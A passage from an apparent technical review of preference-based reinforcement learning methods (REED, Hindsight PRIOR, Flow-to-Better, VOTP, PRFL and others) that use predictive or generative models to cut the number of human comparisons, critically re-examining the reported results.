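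The distillation version collapsed on both robot-arm tasks in the main experiments, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a target. The scene changes little from one moment to the next in these tasks, and the recorded states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. When the program received images instead of numerical states, the average similarity was 0.7 and the distillation version didn't collapse.

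### What 50 comparisons achieved

The table shows results for a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a running "cheetah", averaged over 10 runs with a simulated labeller that makes no errors. The score is the ratio of the agent's true return to that of an agent trained on the true reward, calculated at each point in training and then averaged. It reflects the speed of learning as well as the final performance, and it can exceed 1.

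| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 (0.31 in the main table) |
| | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Metcalf and colleagues report two different scores for contrastive REED on the quadruped with 50 comparisons. The score is 83% in their abstract and 0.83 ± 0.12 in both their appendix and the 2022 version. It is 0.31 in the main table, where a rival method, MRN, has exactly 0.83 ± 0.12 in the same row. The two table entries were probably swapped.

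The error also affects the averages over all five tasks, which are 0.46 for PEBBLE, 0.64 for contrastive REED and 0.47 for distillation. With 0.83 in place of 0.31, contrastive REED would average 0.69. Distillation's average counts its four collapsed results as zero. On the three tasks above, distillation averages 0.80 and PEBBLE averages 0.52.

The abstract also claims that 50 comparisons with REED match 500 with existing methods. This is true for the quadruped, but on the other two tasks REED with 50 comparisons performs worse than PEBBLE with 500. In the appendix, PEBBLE scored 0.59 on the walker with 250 comparisons and 0.71 on the cheetah with 200, so REED needed about a fifth as many comparisons on the walker and a quarter as many on the cheetah, which is still a large reduction.

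Wrong answers reduced REED's advantage over PEBBLE on the quadruped. When the labeller got 10% of 500 answers wrong, distillation REED's score fell from 1.10 to 0.58 and contrastive REED's fell to 0.64, while PEBBLE's fell from 0.56 to 0.48. With 2,000 answers, distillation REED did worse than PEBBLE. On the walker with 50 answers, both versions of REED still scored twice as high as PEBBLE. Metcalf and colleagues write that REED's benefits are especially pronounced when labels are wrong, but the quadruped results show the opposite.

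To check whether the reward itself had improved, they froze the learned reward functions and trained new agents on them from scratch. REED's rewards again produced better agents than PEBBLE's. On the quadruped, with more than 200 comparisons, the new agents learned faster than agents trained on the true reward.

REED helped less when added to a version of the 2017 method that uses a slower reinforcement learning algorithm. On the walker, it raised the score from 0.51 to 0.58 with 50 comparisons but didn't improve it with 500. The REED paper attributes this to the slow learner's less varied experience, which gives the predictor less to learn from. A world model pretrained on varied recordings wouldn't have this problem.

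### How much of the gain comes from prediction

An encoder trained on every recorded transition might do better just because it has more data, whatever its training task. Metcalf and colleagues tested this on images by replacing the prediction task with one that ignores time. The encoder had to give similar codes to an image and an altered copy of it, such as one that was cropped or had slightly different colours. The scores below are averages over five label budgets from 50 to 1,000.

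| Task, from images | PEBBLE | Altered images | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Quadruped | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Cheetah | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The altered-image task used the distillation loss, so it is fairest to compare it with distillation REED. On the walker, altered images gave about a third of REED's improvement over PEBBLE, and none with only 50 comparisons, which is good evidence that predicting the next state matters there. On the quadruped, they gave 60% of the improvement, so much of the gain seems to come from training the encoder on more images. The cheetah scores are all too low to tell us much. The altered-image task also trained only the encoding of states, whereas REED's task trains the encoding of states and actions together. The test can't separate the effect of that difference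 from the effect of prediction.

Metcalf and colleagues also tested the redesigned network without any prediction task. They concluded that the new design made no meaningful difference, but this is true only for the walker and the quadruped, not for the robot arm. With 2,500 comparisons on the button task, PEBBLE scored 0.37, the redesigned network alone 0.58, and contrastive REED 0.49. On the sweeping task, the scores were 0.15, 0.33 and 0.21, in the same order. With 10,000 comparisons on the sweeping task, REED did slightly better than the redesigned network alone. These results give little reason to think that prediction helped on the arm tasks.

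### Reading importance from attention

REED changes the features behind the reward but doesn't specify how to divide a segment's total reward among its steps. Plain reward models often divide it almost evenly. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) plots the rewards that such a model gave a robot arm closing a box. They were nearly flat, while the true reward changed a lot over the segment. Gao and colleagues explain that the cross-entropy loss stops pushing two segments' totals apart once the preferred one has the higher total, though strictly speaking the push only weakens as the gap grows.

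*Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) uses a world model to decide which steps in a clip should get more of its total reward. The world model is a transformer, a type of network that makes each prediction by combining information from earlier steps in different proportions, called attention weights, which add up to one. Verma and Metcalf reason that the steps most useful for predicting how a clip ends also summarise it best, and that people probably attend to the same steps when they judge it.

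Hindsight PRIOR adapts an existing transformer world model and removes the part that predicts rewards. An autoencoder compresses each state into a code, and the transformer predicts the next code from the states and actions so far. The autoencoder trains only on the agent's exploration before the first questions and then stays fixed. The transformer keeps training on the agent's recordings every 2,000 steps. Unlike REED's model, this one has a decoder and could in principle generate observations, but Hindsight PRIOR never uses it for that.

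Whenever the reward model trains on a clip, the program feeds the clip to the world model and records how much attention the final prediction gives to each earlier state and action. It averages these weights over the transformer's layers and adds the weights for the state and the action at each step, which gives an importance α_t for step t. The training loss becomes

L = cross-entropy + λ · mean over t of (r_t − α_t G)²

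where r_t is the predicted reward at step t and G is the sum of these rewards over the clip.

Suppose a clip has three steps, in which a game character runs to the edge of a platform, jumps, and flies towards a rope. The reward model currently gives each step a reward of 0.5, so G = 1.5.

| | Run-up | Jump | Flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
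| Target | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The squared differences are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.08, so the added term is 0.08 times λ. Training raises the reward for the jump and lowers the other two. The targets add up to 1.5, as the predicted rewards do, so matching them exactly wouldn't change the predicted probability that a person prefers this clip. If the predicted rewards had been −0.5 each, the jump would have a target of −0.9, which is most of the clip's negative reward.

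One weakness of this rule is that attention weights can't be negative, so all the targets in a clip have the same sign. Suppose the jump was a mistake, and the true rewards are 0.8 for the run-up, −0.5 for the jump and 0.3 for the flight. The total is 0.6, so the jump's target is 0.36, the highest of the three. Comparisons with other clips would have to correct this error.

Despite its name, Hindsight PRIOR doesn't have a literal prior over rewards, because its targets change as the reward model and the world model train.

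### A grid, eight facts and 40 comparisons

*Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) introduced a simpler form of the idea and tested it on an eight-by-eight grid in which the agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom right. The added loss pulled the rewards directly towards the attention weights, so the state with the most attention got the highest reward, even in a bad clip. The 2024 version removes this problem for clips that are bad throughout by multiplying the weights by the clip's total reward.

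The 2022 version dealt with bad clips by adding another term to the loss. A separate network took both clips in a pair as input and learned to predict the labeller's answer. The program then calculated how strongly each state affected this prediction and used the result to guide that state's reward, with negative values for every state in the losing clip. This term depends on the labeller's answers, so it isn't a prior in the Bayesian sense.

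The method needed 40 comparisons to learn a reward with the right shape and a policy that reached the goal, while PEBBLE needed 96. But the program computed both terms from eight hand-written facts about the agent's position, such as whether it was at the left edge. One of these facts was whether the agent was in the bottom right corner, which is the goal. A variant that used raw observations also reached the goal, but its rewards were less accurate. Neither the new method nor PEBBLE worked with clips of only three or five steps.

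### Results on robots

The 2024 experiments used REED's three walking and running tasks and added six robot-arm tasks. Scores on the arm tasks compare success rates instead of returns. Hindsight PRIOR and its rivals all extend PEBBLE. Of the rivals, SURF adds comparisons that it labels automatically, RUNE explores where the reward is uncertain, and MRN adjusts the reward according to how well the agent's value estimates predict the answers.

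| Task | PEBBLE | Best of SURF, RUNE and MRN | Hindsight PRIOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Window open | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Door open | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Drawer open | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Sweep into | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Button press | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Door unlock | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Walker | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Cheetah | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Quadruped | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

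Hindsight PRIOR had the best score on all six arm tasks, though often by a small margin. It scored lower than SURF on the walker and made no difference on the quadruped. The abstract reports gains of 20% on the arm tasks and 15% on the other tasks, which match Hindsight PRIOR's scores relative to the average of all four other methods.

Verma and Metcalf also report reaching 80% success with as little as half the feedback. However, they gave every method the same number of answers on each task (100 or 1,000 for walking and running, and 400 to 10,000 for the arm) and, unlike in the REED experiments, didn't repeat the main comparison with fewer answers. They base the claim on the learning curves. On the door-opening task, for instance, Hindsight PRIOR reached 100% success after about 350,000 steps and PEBBLE after about 550,000. Questions arrive during training, so a method can learn faster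 by making better use of the answers, the interaction, or both.

Hindsight PRIOR also tolerated wrong answers well in window opening, the only task used to test this. With 20% wrong answers, it did better than PEBBLE did with none.

Several variants help explain the gains. When every step got an equal share of the total, the agent did about as well as with PEBBLE or slightly better, so giving steps different weights matters. Another variant replaced the attention term with a bisimulation loss, which gives two states similar codes if they have similar rewards and lead to similar states. The reward model then learns about dynamics without assigning credit. This variant improved only slightly on PEBBLE.

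Verma and Metcalf also tried to sharpen the attention weights. They rescaled each clip's weights to run from 0 to 1 and applied a softmax, which exponentiates them and makes them sum to one again. The results stayed about the same. The most important step then has e (about 2.7) times the weight of the least important one, whatever the original weights were. If that works equally well, the method probably depends on the rough ranking of the steps and not on how much attention each one received. They didn't test shuffling the weights, which would have shown whether the ranking matters.

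Verma and Metcalf did not compare Hindsight PRIOR with REED. They used the bisimulation variant to represent methods that only teach the reward model about dynamics, but REED's own results suggest that REED is stronger than that variant. With 100 comparisons on the walker, contrastive REED raised PEBBLE's score from 0.34 to 0.78, while Hindsight PRIOR raised it from 0.46 to 0.60. PEBBLE's scores differ because the two experiments weren't identical, so these gains are only roughly comparable. Still, they cast doubt on the conclusion that assigning credit adds more than learning the dynamics does.

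### Do people judge by what helps prediction?

Hindsight PRIOR assumes that a step which helps to predict the end of a clip also influenced the person's choice. The main direct evidence comes from the world model's attention weights in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game. When the character jumped from a platform to a rope, the model attended to the point where the jump began. Verma and Metcalf report similar overlaps between attention and important moments in two robot-arm tasks. The examples are hand-picked, and nobody asked people which moments had influenced their choices.

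The robot tasks give reason to expect a mismatch. The program receives the positions of the robot and the objects directly, so the latest state and action often contain nearly everything needed to predict the next state. An ideal predictor could then ignore the rest of the clip, and nearly all the credit would go to the final step. Attention that is spread more widely may reflect how the network was trained more than how the task works.

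The justification for using attention also changed between the two papers. In 2022, Verma and Metcalf defined important states as those the agent visits often, and used attention to measure this. In 2024, they described important states as those that summarise what happened. These can be very different states, as when a robot arm spends most of a clip moving through empty space but a person judges the clip by the moment the arm drops a glass.

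Hindsight PRIOR tested a related point by making λ so large that the attention term dominated training, and the agent learned nothing. The paper takes this to show that the targets aren't specific to the task. But a reward of zero at every step also makes the attention term zero, so the agent would have failed even if the attention had matched people's judgement perfectly. The paper acknowledges that the assumption may fail and that different people may find different states important, and it leaves both questions to future work.

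Later methods get information about importance from other sources. Gao and colleagues take it from one expert demonstration. Their program measures how far each step of a clip is from the nearest step in the demonstration and gives closer steps more weight:

w_t = exp(−d_t/τ) / Σ exp(−d_k/τ)

Here d_t is the distance for step t, and a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the closest steps. The Bradley–Terry formula then uses the weighted sum of the rewards. With 100 comparisons from existing recordings, this method averaged a 62% success rate over eight robot-arm tasks, compared with 45% for a plain reward model. Preference Transformer, which learns the weights from the comparisons alone, averaged 34%. So attention weights can make results worse when they are learned only from the labels. Gao and colleagues didn't test Hindsight PRIOR, and the demonstration gave their method information that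 the other two lacked, so their results don't show whether a demonstration is a better guide than a world model.

*PRIMT* (2025) adds synthetic trajectories and a loss designed to identify which steps caused the outcome. Its learned rewards tracked task progress more closely than those of RL-VLM-F, which gets its comparisons from a vision-language model. RL-VLM-F's rewards were noisy at individual steps even when they ranked whole trajectories correctly.

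*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses the concern that much of what a world model predicts is irrelevant to the task. Its method, DiTaR, uses the instruction to predict only a task-relevant part of the latent state. The robot gets more reward when its movements are more compatible with these predictions. DiTaR combines this reward with the environment's own reward and an exploration bonus. The extra reward comes from prediction error rather than preference comparisons.

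Other recent work uses the predictive model to choose actions. UBP2, a planning method by Nabail and colleagues, learned robot-arm tasks from less data than preference methods that have no world model.

*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pretrained generative robot policy and uses no reward model. In each round, a person picks the best of the robot's attempts. The program trains one branch of the policy on those picks and another on all the successful attempts so far, then exaggerates the difference between them. After 150 attempts, a real robot arm lifted an object to 19.8 cm instead of 10.7 cm. Rho and colleagues cite REED as earlier work on reducing the amount of feedback needed, but in their experiments they compare PrefPI only with other ways of adapting a pretrained policy.

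## Flow-to-Better and VOTP: learning from ten comparisons

REED and Hindsight PRIOR learn to predict from an agent's own experience, and even REED's smallest experiments used 50 comparisons. Flow-to-Better and VOTP (video-based optimal transport preference) can work with about ten. Flow-to-Better trains a generative model on recordings of the task itself, while VOTP uses a non-generative video network pretrained on other data. Comparing the two gives some evidence on whether a pretrained model has to be generative to reduce the number of comparisons people have to make.

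Both methods work offline from a fixed set of recordings, as Sim-OPRL does, but people compare the recordings themselves and not imagined trajectories.

### Turning a trajectory into a better one

*Flow to Better* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trains the agent without step rewards, because comparisons give little information about individual steps. Its method generates good trajectories for the agent to imitate.

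The program first uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a model to the comparisons. This model gives each whole trajectory a single score. The program then uses the model to score every unlabelled recording and sorts the recordings into blocks, typically 20, from worst to best. Labels that a program supplies in this way are called pseudo-labels.

Next, the program trains a diffusion model to turn a trajectory from one block into one from the block above. It takes a better trajectory, adds random noise ε, and trains a network to recover the noise:

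L = ‖ε − ε_θ(τ⁺_t, τ⁻, t)‖²

Here τ⁺_t is the better trajectory with noise added, t is the noise level, τ⁻ is a trajectory from the block below, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. To improve a real trajectory, the program gives it to the network as τ⁻, starts from pure noise and removes the noise in 1,000 steps. Because every training pair comes from neighbouring blocks, the model learns improvements of a fairly constant size.

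On the walking and running tasks, the program then improves each of the 300 highest-scoring recordings several times. It keeps a new version only if its score is at least 5% higher than the last. The agent learns to copy the actions in the best results.

For a one-legged hopping robot, this raised the trajectories' average true return from 1,441 to 3,079, but the best return rose only from 3,189 to 3,295. The diffusion model mostly turned mediocre trajectories into ones about as good as the best recordings. The new trajectories also followed the simulator's physics closely. Their errors stayed low over all 1,000 steps, while a model that predicted one step at a time accumulated errors.

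With 15 simulated answers per task, Flow-to-Better averaged 85.5 on six walking and running tasks, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. An agent trained on a plain reward model averaged 69.4. On five robot-arm tasks with 30 answers each, Flow-to-Better had a success rate of 70%, compared with 10% for the plain reward model. With answers from people, Flow-to-Better averaged 77.4 against 63.7 on nine walking and running data sets.

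Zhang and colleagues argue that scoring whole trajectories is easier than learning step rewards. In the hopping task, predicted scores correlated at 0.99 with true returns, while predicted step rewards correlated at 0.94 with true step rewards. But their score model adds up a network's outputs over all the steps, so it has the same form as a plain reward model. Totals are easier to predict partly because errors at individual steps cancel out. The pattern also failed in the button-pressing task, where the correlation was 0.56 for scores and 0.60 for step rewards, although Zhang and colleagues write that it held without exception.

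Flow-to-Better has no prior over rewards. Its diffusion model starts training only after the score model has learned from the comparisons, so it can't influence what the score model learns. The diffusion model helps the agent make better use of a rough ranking.

### Spreading ten labels with optimal transport

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) present VOTP in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. VOTP assumes that people judge behaviour by how it looks, so an unlabelled clip that looks like one a person preferred is probably good too.

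VOTP uses S3D, a pretrained network, to turn each clip into a list of numbers. S3D was pretrained on HowTo100M, a large collection of narrated videos of everyday human activities, and VOTP doesn't train it any further. S3D only extracts features, so it can't produce frames, predict what happens next or assign a probability to a video.

The program then matches labelled clips to unlabelled ones by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move piles of material from one set of places to another. There are N labelled clips, each with a mass of 1/N, and M unlabelled clips, each of which must receive a mass of 1/M. Moving mass from clip i to clip k costs c(i, k) per unit, the distance between the two clips' features. The transport plan μ states how much mass goes from each labelled clip to each unlabelled one, and the program chooses it to minimise

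Σ c(i, k) μ(i, k), where Σ_k μ(i, k) = 1/N and Σ_i μ(i, k) = 1/M

An exact solution takes a lot of computation, so VOTP uses a standard approximation, Sinkhorn's algorithm, which spreads the mass a little more evenly.

The plan gives a preference score for any two unlabelled clips X and Y. Suppose that there are K labelled pairs without ties, and write w for the winner of each and l for the loser. With the sign chosen so that a positive score favours X, the score is

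S(X, Y) = (N²/K) · Σ [ μ(w, X) μ(l, Y) − μ(w, Y) μ(l, X) ]

The first product is large if X matches the winner and Y matches the loser. The second is large if X matches the loser and Y matches the winner. The factor N²/K keeps the score between −1 and 1.

Luu and colleagues label one unlabelled pair at a time, so M = 2 and each clip must receive half of the total mass. The formula then simplifies. For each labelled pair, take the share of the winner's mass that goes to X and subtract the share of the loser's mass that goes to X. The score is the average of these differences. For example, suppose a person preferred clip A to B and clip C to D, and the plan divides their masses like this:

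| Labelled clip | Share sent to X | Share sent to Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (preferred to B) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C (preferred to D) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The first pair contributes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the second contributes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the score is 0.4 and X gets the pseudo-label "preferred". The program discards pairs whose scores are too close to zero. Luu and colleagues set the cut-off between 0.35 and 0.45 for robot-arm tasks and at 0.15 or 0.2 for walking and hopping. The program would keep this pair with a cut-off of 0.35 but discard it with one of 0.45.

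If X was filmed in poor light and looks unlike all the labelled clips, a rule that simply matches the most similar clips might match everything to Y. Optimal transport must still send half of the mass to X, so only the differences between the labelled clips matter. But the score doesn't measure whether X and Y resemble any labelled clip. Adding the same amount to all of X's distances leaves the plan unchanged, so a pair of completely unfamiliar clips can still get a confident label.

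VOTP uses ten labelled pairs to compute scores for 10,000 unlabelled pairs in the walking and hopping tasks and 50,000 in the arm tasks. It then trains an ordinary reward model on the real labels and the pseudo-labels it kept. In the simulated experiments, this reward model takes the robot's state as input, not S3D's features. The pretrained network therefore contributes pseudo-labels rather than the reward model's features or starting weights. Since the pseudo-labels depend on the person's ten labels, they aren't a prior in the Bayesian sense. The assumption behind them resembles the Gaussian process prior of Bıyık and colleagues, in which similar trajectories have similar rewards.

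### More pairs from the same answers

Pseudo-labels don't require a pretrained model. SURF gets them from the reward model it is training, which can reinforce that model's early mistakes. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiRE, which infers extra pairs by logic alone.

LiRE uses ordinary comparison questions to build a ranked list of clips. The person compares each new clip with the middle clip in the list, then with the middle clip of the upper or lower half, and so on. Placing an eighth clip in a list of seven takes at most three questions, and the finished list implies an answer for all 28 possible pairs. With 100 questions per list, each question yielded about 11 pairs on average. The implied answers add no information beyond the person's own answers, and they are right only if the person's preferences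 are consistent. But they give the reward model comparisons between each clip and many others, and therefore a rough measure of how large the differences are.

LiRE also replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)), which requires both rewards to be positive. The new formula depends on the ratio of the rewards and spreads out the values of the best clips. In a lever-pulling task with 500 comparisons, a plain reward model gave a success rate of 51%. Ranked lists alone raised it to 58%, the new formula alone to 70%, and both together to 96%. VOTP uses the same formula on its arm tasks.

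### The comparison at ten labels

Luu and colleagues gave each method ten labelled pairs per task and tested it on four walking and hopping data sets and four robot-arm tasks. The labels were simulated except on one hopping data set, where simulated labels hadn't worked for any of the baselines, so people labelled the pairs instead. The table shows average scores for walking and hopping and average success rates for the robot arm.

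| Method | Predictive or pretrained model | Locomotion | Robot arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward of zero everywhere | none | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Comparisons alone | none | 65.3 | 31.0 |
| SURF | none | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| LiRE | none | 83.2 | 64.0 |
| Flow-to-Better | diffusion model trained on the task's recordings | 85.4 | 48.6 |
| VOTP | pretrained video network, not generative | 92.8 | 67.6 |
| True reward | none | 93.6 | 71.0 |

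The row for a reward of zero comes from a separate test. Offline algorithms stay close to recorded behaviour, so with no reward to maximise, the agent roughly imitates the recordings. On the arm tasks, this gave a 51% success rate. The plain reward model did worse, at 31%, and Flow-to-Better did slightly worse. Choi and colleagues had warned that offline agents can score well on popular benchmarks even with a wrong reward, and collected new data sets for this reason. Measured from the zero-reward score, VOTP achieved about five sixths of the possible gain and LiRE about two thirds.

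VOTP's lead over LiRE comes almost entirely from two of the eight tasks. On the hopping task with human labels, VOTP scored 91.1 and LiRE 52.1. On the plate-sliding task, their success rates were 58% and 38%. On the other six tasks, LiRE scored higher on four, tied on one and was about one point behind on one. LiRE's four printed locomotion scores average 84.9, not the reported 83.2, which makes it almost equal to Flow-to-Better.

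The comparison favoured Flow-to-Better's rivals. Luu and colleagues tuned VOTP's cut-off and the settings of most other baselines, but they ran Flow-to-Better with its default settings because each run took about two days. Flow-to-Better had also done much better on arm tasks in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, which used 30 labels and different recordings. It reached 97% for sweeping an object into a hole in those tests, compared with 57% in Luu and colleagues' comparison.

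A VOTP run takes less than two hours, including about an hour and a half to train the policy. Extracting features from 50,000 clips takes another 20 minutes, and labelling 10,000 pairs from ten answers takes a few seconds. These figures exclude pretraining S3D. Zhang and colleagues report that Flow-to-Better takes about 36 hours on locomotion tasks but only 15 on the arm, so the difference in running time between the two methods depends on trajectory length.

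### What the video network contributes

Luu and colleagues also tried VOTP with other encoders. Video networks generally worked better than the image encoders CLIP and R3M, especially in walking and door opening, which suggests that information about movement helps. InternVideo's pretraining combines generative and discriminative tasks, so comparing it with S3D is a rough test of whether generative pretraining matters. Luu and colleagues preferred S3D because it performed robustly with only 31 million weights, compared with InternVideo's 478 million. The two networks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of generative training, but the result gives no reason to think that VOTP needs it.

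The transport step also matters. Luu and colleagues replaced it with three simpler rules based on the same features: copying the label of the most similar pair, comparing clips with the average winner and loser, and averaging all the labels weighted by similarity. All three did worse overall.

Luu and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels on seven data sets. On six of them, 90% to 99% of the labels were correct, but on the seventh, sweeping an object into a hole, only 67% were. VOTP's success rate on that task was 58%, compared with 47% for a reward of zero and 66% for the true reward. A network trained on human activities may miss a detail as small as whether the object lands in the hole, although Luu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

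The VOTP experiments also varied the number of labels from 5 to 1,000. Learning from comparisons alone took roughly 50 to 100 labels to match training on the true reward in the locomotion tasks, and around 1,000 in the arm tasks. VOTP needed fewer labels than its rivals on every task except one walking data set. Its advantage was clearest in door opening, where it reached an 84% success rate with ten labels, compared with 79% for an agent trained on the true reward.

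When Luu and colleagues changed the lighting, textures or background of the unlabelled clips but not the labelled ones, VOTP's average success on two arm tasks stayed between 74% and 82%, compared with 78% without changes. This robustness is an advantage of features pretrained on varied video, because an encoder trained only on a task's own recordings could not have learned which visual differences to ignore.

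### Human labels and a real robot

Four people without a robotics background labelled clips for the arm tasks, and three locomotion data sets already had human labels. VOTP's average over these seven tasks fell only from 78.6 with simulated labels to 75.5 with human labels. The largest drop was on a walking data set, from 108.1 to 90.8.

In the real-robot tests, an arm had to lift a banana or open a drawer. A person controlled the arm by keyboard to record 40 attempts at the banana task and 50 at the drawer task, about half of them successful. The only feedback the robot received was five comparisons for the banana and ten for the drawer. VOTP also used 2,000 unlabelled pairs for the banana and 3,000 for the drawer.

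| Method | Lift banana (5 labels) | Open drawer (10 labels) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating the recordings | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Comparisons alone | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| VOTP | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With ten attempts per task, chance could easily explain VOTP's lead of three successes in one task and two in the other. The learned rewards are more informative than these counts. In a failed attempt to lift the banana, the plain reward model gave high rewards to the second half of the clip, while VOTP's model clearly separated failure from success. The policies in these tests also received S3D's features as input, so VOTP's advantage over comparisons alone probably came from the pseudo-labels rather than better vision.

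### More experience instead of more answers

A diffusion model can also generate extra experience for an agent that is still acting and asking people for preferences. *Sample-Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Diffusion Models*, a 2025 workshop paper by Feng, Wang and colleagues, adds such a model to PEBBLE and calls the result PRIDE. The diffusion model trains periodically on the agent's recorded transitions and generates many new ones, and the agent then trains on a mixture of the two. People compare only real clips, so the generated data never enter the reward model's training.

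The experiments measured savings in interaction and in labels separately. To measure savings in interaction, they first gave PRIDE and PEBBLE the same number of simulated answers, 1,000 or 2,000 on the three walking and running tasks. PRIDE learned faster on all three and reached a higher final score on two. It also learned faster in pressing a button and opening a door, but made little difference in opening a drawer or sweeping an object into a hole.

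In the other experiment, PRIDE did as well as or better than PEBBLE on four tasks with half as many answers, and reached a similar final score on the running task with a quarter as many. The diffusion model adds no data for training the reward model, so it must reduce the number of answers needed indirectly. The agent may learn more from an imperfect reward, or it may improve sooner and so produce more useful clips to compare.

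Generated experience also lets the agent train more often for each real step, which can by itself speed up learning. Feng and colleagues didn't test how much of the improvement came from this. Their published algorithm applies PEBBLE's reward updates only to real experience, so some of the generated experience may have outdated rewards.

PRIDE is also sensitive to how much of its training data is generated. On the four-legged walker, the agent did best when half was generated and learned slowly when the share was 30% or 100%. The benefit of generated data also varied when Zhang and colleagues used Flow-to-Better's diffusion model to produce extra data for agents that already had the true reward. The average score rose from 82.8 to 87.5 with one offline algorithm, but only from 89.7 to 90.2 with another.

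## PRFL and PRISM: video generators turned into reward models

VOTP's video network can't generate anything. PRFL (process reward feedback learning) and PRISM (preference representation in intermediate states of diffusion models) build reward models from networks that do generate video, so they test generative pretraining more directly. Unlike the earlier methods, they learn from people's judgments of how good a generated video was rather than how well an agent behaved in it, so a lifelike clip of a robot dropping a glass should score highly.

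### Scoring a video before it is finished

Most current video generators are diffusion models, like the one in Flow-to-Better, or closely related models. To save computation, they remove noise from an autoencoder's latent codes instead of from frames, and decode them into frames only once the noise is gone.

To train the generator behind PRFL, a program takes the latent x₀ of a real video and mixes it with random noise x₁:

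x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

The noise level t runs from 0 for a clean video to 1 for pure noise, so at t = 0.8 the mixture is 20% video. The network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from video to noise, and it generates a video by moving the opposite way in small steps. Because it trains at every noise level, its activations (the numbers each block passes to the next) have to contain information about the video even when noise hides most of it.

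Such a generator needs few additions to become a reward model. The program encodes a labelled video, adds a random amount of noise, runs the result through the generator's first few blocks and reads out the activations. A small attention layer takes a weighted average of the activations, and a small network turns that average into a score. People judge only the finished video, and the program uses their label at every noise level. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) had already scored partly denoised images in this way.

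Most other video reward models build on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and have learned mainly from clean pictures. They can score an unfinished video only after it has been decoded into frames. Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a model called VideoAlign in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, the paper that introduced PRFL. They removed the remaining noise in a single step before decoding, but VideoAlign's scores still swung widely between noise levels. Decoding also takes a lot of computation when the score is used to train the generator, because the training program has to trace the effect of each weight through the decoder for every frame.

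### PRFL: portraits labelled good or bad

PRFL's reward model starts from Wan2.1-I2V-14B, a generator with 14 billion weights that animates a still image. Mi and colleagues collected about 31,000 portrait videos and had the generator make a new video from the first frame and a caption of each. Each new video took half an hour to generate on a single graphics processor, for a total of roughly 15,500 hours. Professional annotators then rated the generated videos for physical plausibility and for deformed bodies. The researchers kept about 24,000 that were clearly good or clearly bad on both counts.

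Each label rates a single video rather than comparing two. Mi and colleagues also paired good videos with bad ones at random and trained on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Accuracy was 79.9%, against 80.1% with the plain labels.

The main version uses the first 8 of the generator's 40 blocks and retrains them along with the scoring head. The table shows the share of about 400 test videos that each model classified correctly.

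| Reward model | What trained on PRFL's labels | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VideoPhy (vision-language) | nothing | 77.0% |
| VideoAlign (vision-language) | nothing | 78.8% |
| Wan2.1, frozen | head only | 78.8% |
| Wan2.1, first 8 blocks | head and blocks | 84.2% |
| Wan2.1, first 16 blocks | head and blocks | 85.5% |
| Wan2.1, all 40 blocks | head and blocks | 83.3% |

The vision-language models judged clean videos, and Mi and colleagues chose the cut-off between good and bad that gave these models the highest test accuracy. This favoured them, but they had never been trained on these labels, which probably hurt them more. The frozen generator did no better than VideoAlign, and it took the lead only after Mi and colleagues retrained the blocks on about 23,500 labels. There were so few test videos that differences of a point or two between the last three rows could be due to chance.

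Accuracy hardly depended on the noise level, at 83.4% both for nearly clean videos and for those with t above 0.8. With the Bradley–Terry loss, it rose with noise from 73.5% to 87.8%. Adding noise can't reveal more of a video's defects, but the generator's features may work better on noisy input. The reward model also receives the caption and the starting image, and some of these probably lead to bad videos more often than others. Mi and colleagues didn't test how well the caption and image alone predict the label.

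To improve a generator with this reward model, PRFL starts from noise, partially denoises it to a randomly chosen noise level, and scores the unfinished video. It then updates the generator's weights to raise the score, backpropagating through only the last denoising step before scoring. These updates alternate with ordinary training on real videos to limit reward hacking.

The standard method, which decodes the frames and scores them, ran out of memory on full 81-frame videos. When it decoded only the first frame, it needed 55 GB and 72 seconds per training step. PRFL scored the whole video and needed 67 GB and 51 seconds per step. The paper's claim of a large memory saving is therefore true only in comparison with decoding all 81 frames.

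The next table shows what the training did to a text-to-video version of Wan2.1, using Mi and colleagues' own test prompts.

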